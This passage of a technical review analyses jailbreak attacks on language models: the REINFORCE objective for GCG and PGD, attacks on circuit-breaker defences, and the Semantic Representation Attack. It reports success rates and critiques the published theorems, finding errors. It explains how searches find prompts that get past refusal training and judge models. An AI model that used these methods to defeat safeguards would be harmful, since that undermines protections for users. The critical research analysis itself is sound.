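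"Distributional" means that the objective counts every answer in proportion to its probability, but in practice the attack uses at most four: the seed, the greedy answer (the single most likely one), one random answer and a stored harmful one. Only one of these is a random draw, and the attackers chose not to correct for the resulting bias. On Llama 3, adding the random answer to the fixed opening barely changed the success rate, from 35% to 36%, and completing the seed to a longer text gave 34%. Most of the gain came from storing a harmful answer, which raised the rate to 56%, and including the greedy answer, which raised it to 73%.

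The objective is semantic because a judge scores what the answer means. HarmBench's judge replies "yes" or "no" to the question of whether an answer fulfils the request. The reward compares the probability of "yes" with that of the most likely alternative:

$$R(y) = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{other}}}.$$

Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a reward of 0.75. In practice, the reward is nearly always close to 0 or 1, which leaves few intermediate values to guide the search. The GCG version therefore also has the judge score the beginning of each answer separately.

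### Success rates and cost

The main experiments used 200 plain requests from HarmBench and five open models. The table shows the share of requests for which HarmBench's judge classified the greedy answer as harmful.

| Model | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, fixed opening | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
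| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The new objective did better in all ten comparisons, although PGD gained only five points on Llama 2. Some successful answers began with a refusal and then gave the harmful content, so an objective that scores only the opening would have rated those prompts poorly. The prompts were no more natural than before, and the suffixes that Geisler and colleagues print are still strings of unrelated word fragments.

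A REINFORCE step takes much longer than an ordinary one. On Llama 3, an ordinary GCG step took 1.3 seconds. A REINFORCE step took 2.6 seconds when the answers were short refusals and 13.2 seconds when they were long and harmful, mostly because the attack had to compute the probability of a long answer for every candidate prompt. On average, a REINFORCE step took 9.4 times as long as an ordinary one with GCG and 33.3 times as long with PGD, whose ordinary steps are fast. To make the comparison fair, Geisler and colleagues let ordinary GCG run for ten times as many steps on 50 requests. On Llama 3, the REINFORCE attacks still did better for most running times, so the extra computation does not explain the whole gain.

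The judge is a more serious concern. In the GCG experiments, the same judge guided the search and scored the results, so the attack could have exploited the judge's mistakes. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's shortcomings affect their objective, but they saw no systematic problem in a random selection of answers. The PGD experiments offer a partial check because they used a smaller judge to guide the search than to score the results. On Gemma 1.1 2B, the smaller judge accepted 96% of the answers, while the final judge accepted 70% of answers of the same length. When the attack targeted a fixed opening instead, the rates were 66% and 58%. The search had evidently adapted to the judge that guided it, but the REINFORCE objective still clearly outperformed the fixed opening under the final judge.

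*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tested defences with reinforcement learning, reports a cruder form of the same problem. One attack scored highly by using repetition to exploit a known bias of language models, so its score was little indication of how robust the defence was. The study recommends using scores that closely match real success and examining what the attack does.

Geisler and colleagues also note that they test only the greedy answer. Even when the greedy answer to a prompt is harmful, the model may still refuse when it samples its words, as it does in most products. This limitation matters here because the attack uses the greedy answer in its loss and favours prompts for which that answer is harmful.

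### Circuit breakers

The most demanding test was against circuit breakers. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes this defence, which is designed to work even after an attacker has got past the refusal. Circuit breakers change the model's activations while it is producing harmful text, so that it can't continue coherently, whereas refusal training mainly changes how an answer begins.

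The training compares the activations of the original model, $h_{\text{orig}}$, with those of the modified one, $h_{\text{new}}$. On harmful text, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0, \cos(h_{\text{orig}}, h_{\text{new}})\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so training turns the activations until they are at right angles to their original direction. On ordinary text, a second loss, $\lVert h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{new}} \rVert_2$, keeps them close to their original values. The harmful examples often leave out the request, so the model learns to react to the answer it is writing, whatever the prompt.

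On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuit breakers cut GCG's success rate from 44.5% to 2.5% and prefilling's from 84.9% to 3.3%, while the score on a conversation benchmark fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. With this defence, the right opening rarely leads to a harmful answer, so the defence is a natural test for an objective that scores the rest of the answer.

Geisler and colleagues attacked the defended model with two openings, the usual one and one from AdvPrefix. GCG used the opening as its target, and the REINFORCE version used it as the seed.

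| Model | Opening | GCG | GCG with REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Usual | 35% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | AdvPrefix | 70% | 81% |
| With circuit breakers | Usual | 2% | 23% |
| With circuit breakers | AdvPrefix | 14% | 48% |

On the undefended model, a better phrase reached 70%, close to the new objective's 73%. This suggests that much of GCG's trouble on Llama 3 came from a bad phrase. Against circuit breakers, a better phrase alone reached only 14%, but combining it with the new objective reached 48%. The seed opening still matters, even though the objective doesn't require the model to produce it.

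The paper's abstract gives a larger jump, from 2% to 50%. The 50% comes from seeding the attack with the undefended model's harmful answers, so it covers only requests for which an attack on that model had already succeeded. If those are the 73% in the table, half of them is about 37% of all requests. The fair comparison with GCG's 2% is 23%. The defended model's answers also often ended in a kind of stutter, so some of the successes may have been of little use.

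Other evidence had already cast doubt on the defence. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) describes an attack that succeeded every time, whereas the defence's developers had measured a 9.6% success rate for the same kind of attack. The attack changes the numerical vectors that represent the input tokens, which an attacker can't do by typing text. Its success shows that the model could still produce harmful answers, but not that a written prompt could easily bring them out.

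### Later tests of the objective

Later comparisons confirm an advantage over GCG, though usually a smaller one. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) tested both attacks on 100 HarmBench requests, using half as many steps and scoring the answers with StrongREJECT, a judge designed to accept fewer false successes. The team comes from the same university as most of the REINFORCE team, and the two papers share an author. The table shows how often a single sampled answer was harmful, and how often at least one of 50 was.

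| Model | GCG, one answer | REINFORCE, one answer | GCG, any of 50 | REINFORCE, any of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 37% | 65% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3% | 4% | 12% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B, "deeply aligned" | 6% | 12% | 37% | 54% |

The new objective's lead against circuit breakers had shrunk to one point. The shorter search and the different judge could both have contributed. Sampling instead of taking the greedy answer is a less likely cause, because Beyer and colleagues found no significant difference between the two across their experiments. The new objective helped more on the last model, which Qi and colleagues had trained to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. A target that covers more than the opening should have an advantage against such a model.

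Beyer and colleagues also looked at how the answers changed during an attack. GCG made refusals rarer, but on most models the other answers became hardly any more harmful. They expected REINFORCE to behave differently because it rewards harmfulness directly, but found almost the same pattern. Using StrongREJECT inside the attack as well made little difference, and they could not explain the result. The seed may play a part, because it keeps the early search close to GCG's. The finding still weakens the claim that rewarding meaning fixes the problem of empty or irrelevant answers.

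Xiu and colleagues used the objective as a baseline for their own attack, giving every method the same number of steps. On AdvBench, REINFORCE averaged 52.5% over four models, compared with 25.5% for GCG and 29.0% for AdvPrefix. But on Llama 3 it reached only 27%, below GCG's 42%, the reverse of the original result on that model. An improved version of GCG that still used a fixed opening did slightly better than REINFORCE and needed less computation per step.

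Xu and colleagues tested REINFORCE on agents, which are models that can use tools. With Llama-3.1-8B, REINFORCE raised GCG's success rate from 37.5% to 50.6% on harmful tasks that the user requests, and from 30% to 47% when the attack was hidden in material the agent reads. In a simulated shop, where the aim was to make the agent choose the wrong product, the success rate rose from 0% to 6.7%.

They also proved that maximising the expected score has more in common with targeting a phrase than it seems. Taking the logarithm of the objective gives

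$$\nabla \log J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\nabla \log p(y \mid x)\right], \qquad \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, R(y)}{J(x)}.$$

The right-hand side is the gradient an attacker would get by targeting exact texts, as GCG does, if those texts were drawn from $\pi$, which favours answers that are both likely and harmful. In the egg example, $\pi$ puts all its weight on the instructions. Targeting an exact text is therefore sound if the attacker picks it from the harmful answers the model is already likely to give, and picks again whenever the prompt changes.

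Sampling from $\pi$ is hard because harmful answers are rare at the start. Xu and colleagues instead build targets by inserting the action the attacker wants into the agent's own attempts at the task. Their attack beat REINFORCE on all three benchmarks and both models they tested, by 1 to 30 points. But the comparison favours their approach because the goal was a particular tool name or product code, which is much closer to an exact phrase than to a meaning that many answers could express.

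## The Semantic Representation Attack: its objective, search and proofs

The REINFORCE objective estimates how likely a prompt is to produce a harmful answer by sampling a few answers and having a judge score them. The Semantic Representation Attack targets the same probability without estimating it. Lian and colleagues lengthen a request with words to which the model already assigns a high probability of coming next. They argue that such fluent prompts make many wordings of the harmful answer likely at once. They presented the method at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 and extended it in May 2026. In the conference abstract, they promise "rigorous theoretical guarantees for semantic convergence". Their mathematics on fluent prompts is mostly sound, but the theorem that connects fluency with meaning fails.

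### One meaning, many wordings

For a request $q$ and added text $x$, the attacker's stated goal is

$$\max_x \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_\Phi} p(y \mid q, x), \qquad \text{with } p(y \mid q, x) > \delta \text{ for every } y \in \mathcal{Y}_\Phi.$$

Here $\Phi$ is a meaning, $\delta$ is a small positive probability, and $\mathcal{Y}_\Phi$ is the equivalence class of all answers with that meaning, however they are worded. For a question about boiling an egg, the class would include instructions that start with "Here is how to boil an egg" and ones that start with "Place the egg in".

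The sum is the total probability of acceptable answers, the same ideal that AdvPrefix and REINFORCE approximate. *SePer* (2025) measures how much retrieved documents help a language model. It uses a similar calculation over meanings, which it estimates from sampled answers.

The condition on $\delta$ is new, and no prompt can meet it if we take it literally. The probabilities of different complete answers add up to at most 1, so fewer than $1/\delta$ of them can be above $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.001$, that allows fewer than 1,000 answers. But the class is unlimited, because you can always add another harmless sentence to a set of egg instructions. The condition therefore makes sense only if we limit the class to a short list of typical answers.

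In the theory, a function $\mathcal{R}$ maps each text to a point in an abstract space of meanings. In the experiments, $\mathcal{R}$ is HarmBench's judge, which reads the answer and the original request, but not the added text. If the verdict is yes, the answer has the meaning $\Phi$. The attack's "semantic representation" is therefore only a yes-or-no verdict.

A verdict of this kind groups texts much more coarsely than equivalence in meaning would. *SePer* counts two texts as equivalent only if each entails the other. "Boil the egg for six minutes" and "Boil the egg for twelve minutes" fail that test, but both answer the question, so the judge would put them in one class. It would also put every rejected answer in one class, whether it is a refusal, a poem or a recipe for soup.

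Sorting answers by a single verdict is coarse, but it puts every answer in exactly one of two groups, "accepted" or "not accepted". *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) instead groups answers by entailment in both directions, and describes its test as slightly "soft". Text A can match B, and B can match C, without A matching C, so there is no unique set of classes, although this rarely matters in practice. The single verdict avoids this problem, but the judge can't detect whether the accepted answers share a meaning.

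Lian and colleagues chose this judge because it agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time in HarmBench's own evaluation, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4. Its instructions suit the purpose fairly well, since they tell it to accept harmful content that comes with warnings, to distinguish discussing a harmful act from carrying out the request, and to require code when the request is for code. In the 2026 version, a check for stock refusal phrases removes the obvious failures before the judge runs.

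### Extending the request

The search begins with the plain request and uses the model's probabilities to find tokens that could naturally follow it. After "Tell me how to boil an egg", likely tokens might form "for a salad" or "without a timer". Each continuation changes the request slightly. The attack submits these variants to the model and passes its answers to the judge. If the judge accepts an answer, the search stops. Otherwise, it extends the variants with more likely tokens and tests again.

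The geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities must also be above a threshold. A model usually assigns high probability to the tokens it generates, so this condition excludes very little, and in practice the judge's verdict decides nearly every case.

That verdict determines when the search stops, but not which variants it tries next. GCG and REINFORCE rank candidate prompts by a loss, but the search of Lian and colleagues has no comparable measure of progress. It extends a variant that almost worked just as it extends one that was flatly refused, by adding words that fit the text so far.

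The search therefore does not use the sum over the equivalence class, so it does not maximise the quantity in Lian and colleagues' definition. A prompt counts as a success once it has produced one accepted answer, however often the model would give such answers. In effect, the attack tries many natural variations of a request until one works. This may well be an effective way to find weaknesses in refusal training, and Lian and colleagues report an average success rate of 89.4% on 18 models.

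The method needs no activations, and it avoids the memory and time that GCG uses to compute gradients. But it needs the model's output probabilities, so the original version can't run directly on a commercial system that returns only text.

### Why likely words keep a text fluent

The rule for choosing words is based on a correct theorem about perplexity. If a text $x$ has a perplexity below some limit $t$, and the model gives the next token $v$ a probability above $1/t$, then the text with $v$ added also has a perplexity below $t$.

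The proof takes three lines. Perplexity is the probability of the whole text raised to the power $-1/N$, so a perplexity below $t$ means that

$$p(x) > t^{-N}.$$

Multiplying by the probability of the next token gives

$$p(x \oplus v) = p(x)\, p(v \mid x) > t^{-N} \cdot t^{-1} = t^{-(N+1)},$$

where $\oplus$ again joins two pieces of text. Raising both sides to the power $-1/(N+1)$ reverses the inequality and shows that the perplexity of $x \oplus v$ is below $t$.

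The same argument works for longer text. If an answer of $M$ tokens has a probability above $t^{-M}$, adding it also keeps the perplexity below $t$. Not every token needs a probability above $1/t$, because a likely token can make up for an unlikely one.

The rule also means that fewer than $t$ tokens can qualify. If $k$ tokens each have a probability above $1/t$, their probabilities add up to more than $k/t$. That sum can't exceed 1, so $k$ must be smaller than $t$.

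With $t = 20$, a token needs a probability above 0.05, so at most 19 tokens can qualify at each step. For a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the rule excludes at least 31,981 of them every time. This reduces the number of possible two-token additions from about a billion to at most 361.

This is a large reduction, but the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the length of the addition. Lian and colleagues calculate that a 40-token addition could take about $1.6 \times 10^{180}$ forms, far more than their figure of $1.33 \times 10^{50}$ for the number of atoms on Earth. If 19 tokens qualified at every step, the fluency rule would still leave $19^{40}$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{51}$, forms, also more than the number of atoms.

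The paper describes the computation its search needs as linear in the length of the added text, but that depends on an optional cap on the number of variants kept at each step. Such a cap makes any search of this kind linear, but it also discards variants that might have worked. The attack is practical because it uses the cap and stops at the first success.

#### Where the guarantee can fail

The theorem also requires the starting text to have a perplexity below the limit, and a plain request may not meet this condition. Lian and colleagues measured the perplexity of the requests in AdvBench on four models. The average was 17.7 on Vicuna 13B, 27.3 on Vicuna 7B, 44.3 on Guanaco 7B and 70.1 on Mistral 7B. With a limit of 20, the average is too high on every model except Vicuna 13B.

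Likely words then lower the perplexity, but not necessarily below the limit. If a ten-token request has a perplexity of 27.3, adding a token with a probability of 0.06, which passes the rule, lowers the perplexity to 26.1. Getting below 20 would take 18 such tokens, or two with a probability of 0.5.

A weaker guarantee holds in every case. The perplexity of the added tokens alone, with each token predicted from everything before it, is below the limit because every one of them passed the threshold. The addition is therefore a predictable continuation of the request, even if the request itself is unusual.

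For their main success rates, though, Lian and colleagues adapted the threshold to each model by admitting the most likely tokens up to a certain share of the total probability. This can admit tokens with a low probability if the model spreads its probability widely. The theorem then applies only with a higher limit, set by the least likely token admitted.

Perplexity is also a limited measure of the paper's "semantic coherence". It measures how well a model can predict a text, and a phrase repeated over and over is easy to predict. An addition can stop mid-sentence and still satisfy the rule, since each token only has to fit what comes before it. The theorem supports a claim that the prompts are predictable, which matters for defences that filter by perplexity, but it doesn't show that the prompts make sense.

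### Does a fluent prompt make synonyms likely?

The central theorem, which Lian and colleagues call the coherence-convergence relationship, is meant to connect fluent prompts with meaning. Let $c$ be the full prompt, including the request and the added text. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be two acceptable answers with the same meaning, cut to the same length. If the prompt and the first answer together have a perplexity below the limit, then according to the theorem

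$$p(y_2 \mid c) > \frac{\delta}{D(y_1, y_2) + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\delta$ is a minimum probability for the first answer, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $D$ is a "distance" between the two answers. If synonyms are close together, the theorem would guarantee that a prompt that makes one likely also makes the others likely.

Everything depends on what the distance measures. In the proof, it is

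$$D(y_1, y_2) = \log \frac{p(y_1 \mid c)}{p(y_2 \mid c)}.$$

This "distance" compares how probable the two answers are, not what they mean. Two unrelated texts with equal probabilities have a distance of zero. The value is also negative whenever the second answer is more probable, but a real distance can't be negative.

Rearranging the definition gives

$$p(y_2 \mid c) = p(y_1 \mid c)\, e^{-D(y_1, y_2)}.$$

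If $p(y_1 \mid c) > \delta$, then $p(y_2 \mid c) > \delta\, e^{-D}$. This is the inequality in the proof, apart from the small constant. It is true, but it only restates the ratio of the two probabilities. To calculate the distance, we must already know the probability of the second answer, which the theorem was supposed to provide.

The exact inequality also does not depend on the assumption that the answers share a meaning. It holds equally well if $y_2$ is a refusal, so one could use the same reasoning to "prove" that a fluent prompt makes the model refuse.

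#### A check with numbers

The next table uses the invented probabilities for suffix A from the earlier egg example. The first answer is "Here is how to boil an egg", with a probability of 0.22. We take $\delta = 0.2$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, treat the refusal as a single text and ignore differences in length. We compute the exact minimum from $\delta\, e^{-(D+\epsilon)}$ and the published minimum from $\delta / (D + \epsilon)$.

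| Second answer | Probability | "Distance" | Exact minimum | Published minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "To boil an egg, start by" | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| "Sure, here is how to boil an egg" | 0.01 | 3.09 | 0.009 | 0.065 |
| Refusal | 0.39 | −0.57 | 0.35 | −0.35 |

The exact minimum is correct in every row, including the refusal's. By this measure, the refusal is much closer to the first answer than "Sure, here is how to boil an egg" is, although only the "Sure" sentence means the same thing as the first answer.

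The published minimum is wrong for both synonyms. It puts the probability of one above 0.99 when it is 0.18, and the probability of the other above 0.065 when it is 0.01. For the refusal, the minimum is negative, so any probability satisfies it.

#### How the bound went wrong

The error comes from two steps that simplify the denominator. Lian and colleagues first replace $e^{D+\epsilon}$ with $1 + D + \epsilon$, which is a good approximation when $D + \epsilon$ is close to zero. They require its absolute value to be below 0.1. This step makes the minimum too high by less than 1%, since $e^z$ is never smaller than $1 + z$.

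They then drop the 1, arguing that it hardly matters when the distance is much larger than zero. The two steps need opposite conditions. The first approximation fails when the distance is large, because $e^D$ grows far faster than $D$, but when the distance is below 0.1, the 1 is by far the largest part of the denominator, so it can't be dropped.

Two equally likely synonyms show how serious this is. Suppose both have a probability of 0.01, with $\delta = 0.008$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$. Their distance is zero, so the theorem requires

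$$p(y_2 \mid c) > \frac{0.008}{0 + 0.001} = 8.$$

No probability can exceed 1. With the 1 left in place, the minimum would be about 0.00799, which is correct. The theorem fails most badly when synonyms are equally likely, which should be its best case.

The problem isn't limited to a few unlucky values. If we ignore the tiny constant, the published bound holds at a positive distance $D$ only when

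$$\frac{p(y_1 \mid c)}{\delta} > \frac{e^D}{D}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $D = 1$, where it equals $e$, or about 2.7. So if the first answer is less than $e$ times as likely as the minimum $\delta$, the bound is false for every positive distance.

In practice, the first answer's probability is usually far above $\delta$, because $\delta$ is extremely small. Lian and colleagues set it to $t^{-M}$ for an answer of $M$ tokens. With the limit $t$ at 20, $\delta$ is about one in ten trillion for a ten-token opening. The published bound can then be true, but it is too small to give any reason to expect that the model will ever produce the synonym.

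#### A more fluent prompt, a weaker guarantee

The theorem has another odd consequence. Before simplifying it for practical use, Lian and colleagues derive the minimum probability of the first answer as

$$\delta = \frac{t^{-(n+M)}}{p(c)},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the prompt. The probability of the prompt is in the denominator, so a more probable prompt gives a smaller guarantee for the answer.

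This is because the perplexity limit applies to the prompt and the answer together. If the prompt is very predictable, the answer can be very unpredictable without pushing the average over the limit.

Suppose a ten-token prompt and a five-token answer have a perplexity limit of 20. If the prompt's perplexity is 20, the answer's probability is guaranteed to be at least $20^{-5}$, or one in 3.2 million. If the prompt's perplexity falls to 10, this guaranteed minimum shrinks by a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, to about one in 3.3 billion. A more fluent prompt may still make the answer more likely, but this argument doesn't support that claim.

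The practical version, $\delta = t^{-M}$, leaves the prompt out. This removes the odd behaviour, but also any connection between how fluent the prompt is and how likely the answer is. The search checks the answer's probability directly.

### One answer as a stand-in for all of them

Lian and colleagues use this theorem to justify a second one. Because nobody can compute the sum over the equivalence class, they replace it with the probability of one representative answer, while requiring the text to stay fluent. They argue that making this answer more likely will "naturally increase" the probability of its synonyms.

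Even if the lower bound on each synonym's probability were correct, raising these bounds wouldn't necessarily maximise the total probability. The proof also uses a mapping between sets of synonyms and meanings that preserves probability to rewrite the sum as an integral, but this adds no information about how the probabilities change when the prompt changes.

The general claim is doubtful because synonyms can take probability from one another. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) studied this effect in *Surface Form Competition*, using multiple-choice tests. A language model can favour a wrong option there because the right one's probability is split across many wordings. For example, "computer" and "PC" may name the same thing, but any probability the model gives to one is unavailable to the other.

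*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the effect as the total probability of all the synonyms minus the probability of the one string that counts. In the egg example, with the "Sure" opening as that string, the difference is 0.60 for suffix A and 0.06 for suffix B. A search that used this opening as its representative answer would choose B, as the fixed-opening loss did, even if both prompts had to be fluent.

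Still, there is a sensible idea behind the claim. We can split the probability of an answer into two factors:

$$p(y \mid c) = C(c)\, w_y(c).$$

Here $C(c)$ is the total probability that the model complies, and $w_y(c)$ is the share of compliant answers that use the wording $y$. If a prompt raises only $C(c)$, the probability of every synonym rises by the same factor. If it changes only the shares, any probability that one synonym gains is lost by the others.

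A single answer is therefore a good stand-in when its share is stable across prompts. In the egg example, the "Sure" opening is a poor stand-in because it makes up 1.6% of the helpful answers with suffix A and 40% with suffix B. A fluent addition might change the shares less than a string of word fragments that GCG has tuned to produce one exact phrase. This hypothesis is reasonable and would support much of what Lian and colleagues want to show, but their theorems neither state nor prove it.

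Evidence from other attacks gives less support to the proof's assumption that synonymous openings have similar probabilities. Zhu and colleagues observed that Llama 3 often starts with "Here" and rarely with "Sure", so synonymous openings can differ greatly in probability. In Geisler and colleagues' REINFORCE run on Llama 3, the "Sure, here is" opening became less likely as the attack moved towards other harmful answers.

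### What a larger target offers

One part of the argument still holds. A set of answers is at least as probable as any single member, because adding more answers to a sum of probabilities can't reduce it. So every prompt that produces the chosen wording also succeeds when any accepted wording counts, and other prompts may succeed too.

This alone doesn't make a good prompt easier to find. While the model refuses every time, the judge's verdicts can't guide the search because they are all the same. The probability of an exact phrase can guide it even when that probability is tiny, although it may lead to the wrong prompt.

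REINFORCE uses a seed answer to get past this stage, while the Semantic Representation Attack relies on likely words and many attempts. Lian and colleagues suggest that refusal training covers a limited set of examples, so natural variations of a request can fall outside it. If so, a successful variant may be only a few words away, and trying likely words is reasonable. This explanation doesn't depend on the theorem about synonyms.

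Accepting any harmful answer is also only partly new. Researchers who test GCG with a judge already count a harmful answer as a success even if it doesn't start with the target phrase. Lian and colleagues differ by running the judge during the search, so they can stop as soon as an answer passes.

### The examples of synonymous answers

To support the theory, Lian and colleagues optimised fluent prompts towards one affirmative opening and looked at what the model wrote. They show three answers for each of two target openings, all for a single harmful request. The answers began with "Certainly" when the target began with "Sure", and vice versa. All six complied, at least in the short extracts printed.

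In examples for two other requests, the model continued from the added text straight into the content, without an affirmative opening. A diagram for another request shows several likely continuations on Llama 3.1 8B that lead to compliant answers.

These examples show that a prompt aimed at one wording can produce another. Lian and colleagues write that the prompts "reliably" do so, but they don't report how many prompts they tried or how often the model gave a synonym. They also don't compare these prompts with unreadable ones such as GCG suffixes, which might produce synonyms just as often. If so, fluency would not be the cause.

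A stronger test would compare fluent and unreadable prompts that make the same opening equally likely, measuring the total probability of all other accepted answers under each. It would need many requests and repeated samples for each prompt, because a single answer can't show whether it is common or rare.

The paper also makes the formal observation that, for a harmful request, some fluent prompt gives two differently worded answers a probability above $\delta$. This is a very modest claim at the $\delta$ used in practice, because many prompts would satisfy it while the model still refused nearly every time.

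### Searching on a second model

The 2026 extension addresses a weakness of the fluency rule. Some models, including Llama 2, concentrate their probability on very few tokens. If one token has a probability of 0.97, all the others share 0.03, and with a limit of 20 only that one token qualifies. The search then has only one path, however many attempts the attacker can make.

The new variant, SRA+, uses a second model with a broader spread of probabilities to propose the additions. Its developers chose Vicuna 7B and used the resulting prompts against other models, so the attack depends on transfer. Any guarantee of fluency now applies only to Vicuna's probabilities, and the target model may assign the same text a lower probability.

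SRA+ can also add several tokens at a time. For a group of $k$ tokens, the product of their probabilities must be above $t^{-k}$, which is looser than testing each token separately. With $t = 20$, a token with a probability of 0.01 would fail on its own because it is below 1/20. If the next token has a probability of 0.5, the pair has a probability of 0.005 and passes because it is above 1/400. The proof about perplexity still holds at the end of each group. The developers argue that a short phrase carries more complete meaning than a single token, which seems plausible.

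A new theorem is supposed to explain why the prompts transfer. Let $p_S(\Phi \mid x)$ and $p_T(\Phi \mid x)$ be the probabilities that the source model and the target model give an answer with the harmful meaning. For any prompt with a perplexity below $t$, the theorem states that

$$\left| p_S(\Phi \mid x) - p_T(\Phi \mid x) \right| \le \epsilon(t) + \delta(p_S, p_T).$$

In this formula, $\delta(p_S, p_T)$ is the largest gap between the two models on perfectly natural prompts, not the minimum probability that $\delta$ denoted earlier. $\epsilon(t)$ is a penalty for allowing less natural prompts.

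The proof defines that penalty as the largest gap on all prompts below the perplexity limit, minus the largest gap on natural prompts. When we add the two terms, the natural-prompt gap cancels, and the bound becomes

$$\left| p_S(\Phi \mid x) - p_T(\Phi \mid x) \right| \le \text{the largest gap on any prompt below the limit}.$$

This is true by definition, since no member of a set can have a larger gap than the largest gap in the set. It would also hold for two models that had nothing in common.

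The penalty grows or stays the same as the limit rises, but only because a higher limit admits more prompts, and adding prompts can't reduce the largest gap. The developers do not calculate the penalty for any pair of models, nor do they show that it is small for fluent prompts or large for GCG's. The theorem therefore can't explain why one kind of prompt transfers better than the other.

The gap on natural prompts can be close to 1, its maximum. When asked "How do I boil an egg?", one model might give instructions 99% of the time, while another that refuses nearly all cooking questions might do so 1% of the time. The gap is then 0.98, even though the question is perfectly fluent. With a gap this large, the bound would allow a prompt that always works on the first model to work only 2% of the time on the second, or even less.

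## What the Semantic Representation Attack achieved in tests

The theorems don't show that fluent prompts make harmful answers likely, or that such prompts transfer, so the evidence that the attack works comes from experiments. Its developers report very high success rates, but how impressive those rates are depends on which models they attacked, how many attempts they allowed and what they counted as a success.

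### Success on 18 open models

In the main test, Lian and colleagues used HarmBench's 200 plain requests and its 100 requests that refer to an accompanying passage. The attack could try up to 25,000 variants of each request, and HarmBench's judge scored the model's most likely answer. The average success rate was 89.4%. The attack reached 100% on 11 of the 18 models and had the highest score on 16.

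The next best method, AutoDAN, averaged 71.6%, and GCG averaged 69.8%. Sending the requests unchanged succeeded 43.4% of the time. Two attacks are named AutoDAN, and the one tested here improves handwritten jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and alters the most promising prompts.

The table shows how much the results vary between models. Its last column gives the results of SRA+, the 2026 version that searches on a second model.

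| Model | No attack | Best other attack | Original version | SRA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 84.5% | 96.8% (AutoDAN) | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.0% | 93.5% (AutoDAN) | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 28.3% | 61.7% (AutoDAN) | 100% | 100% |
| Vicuna 13B | 28.3% | 87.5% (GCG) | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 7B | 20.5% | 78.7% (GCG) | 94.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% | 19.7% (PAIR) | 45.0% | 100% |
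| R2D2 7B | 24.5% | 77.3% (TAP) | 42.0% | 93.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5% | 46.3% (GCG) | 30.3% | 100% |

The original version of the attack had an average success rate of only 39.1% on Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and R2D2. It averaged 99.5% on the other 15 models, but half of the unchanged requests already worked on those models. Zephyr, which has almost no safety training, complied with most requests without any attack.

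On Llama 3.1, the attack still did more than twice as well as any other method. Its success rate rose above 80% when Lian and colleagues allowed more attempts, and they stopped there because of the computation required. On Llama 2, it did worse than GCG.

Mazeika and colleagues trained the model R2D2 specifically to withstand attacks. GCG succeeded with none of the 200 plain requests on R2D2, but TAP succeeded with 76.5% of them. TAP uses another language model to rewrite the whole prompt repeatedly, discarding unpromising versions. The Semantic Representation Attack leaves the request unchanged and only adds words at the end, which may be why R2D2 resisted it better than it resisted TAP.

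On ten of the models with perfect scores, the text that successful attacks added to the prompt averaged between 1.3 and 2.6 tokens, compared with 20 for a GCG suffix. Adding one or two ordinary words was often enough to turn a refusal into an answer, which shows how fragile those refusals were.

This also makes the number of attempts important. The unchanged request got one attempt, while the attack got up to 25,000, although most successes needed far fewer. Beyer and colleagues found with GCG that repeated sampling alone can raise a success rate a great deal. A fair control would send the unchanged request, or the request with randomly chosen likely words, as many times as the attack tries its variants. Without this control, we can't tell how much of the 89.4% comes from the method rather than from repeated attempts.

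The comparison is also slightly inconsistent in how it averages results. For the models that HarmBench covers, the figures for no attack, AutoDAN and GCG match the average of two rates published by HarmBench, one for plain requests and one for requests with a passage. For example, GCG's 46.3% on Llama 2 is halfway between 34.5% and 58%. This average gives the two types of request equal weight, although there are twice as many plain requests. The Semantic Representation Attack's own figures instead fit a simple count out of 300, which weights every request equally. Using that method throughout would lower the no-attack average from 43.4% to 39.7% and raise AutoDAN's from 71.6% to 72.1%, without changing the overall ranking.

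### Near-perfect scores for SRA+

In 2026, Lian and colleagues tested SRA+ on 26 open models and reported an average success rate of 99.7%. It reached 100% on 24 models, 99.3% on Qwen3 30B and 93% on R2D2. The original version averaged 84.4% on the same models. On Llama 2, the success rate rose from 30.3% (7B), 19% (13B) and 17.3% (70B) to 100% for all three sizes, even though SRA+ had a tenth of the search budget.

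If these figures hold up, Llama 2 resisted the original version mainly because the search ran out of likely words to try, not because its refusals were robust.

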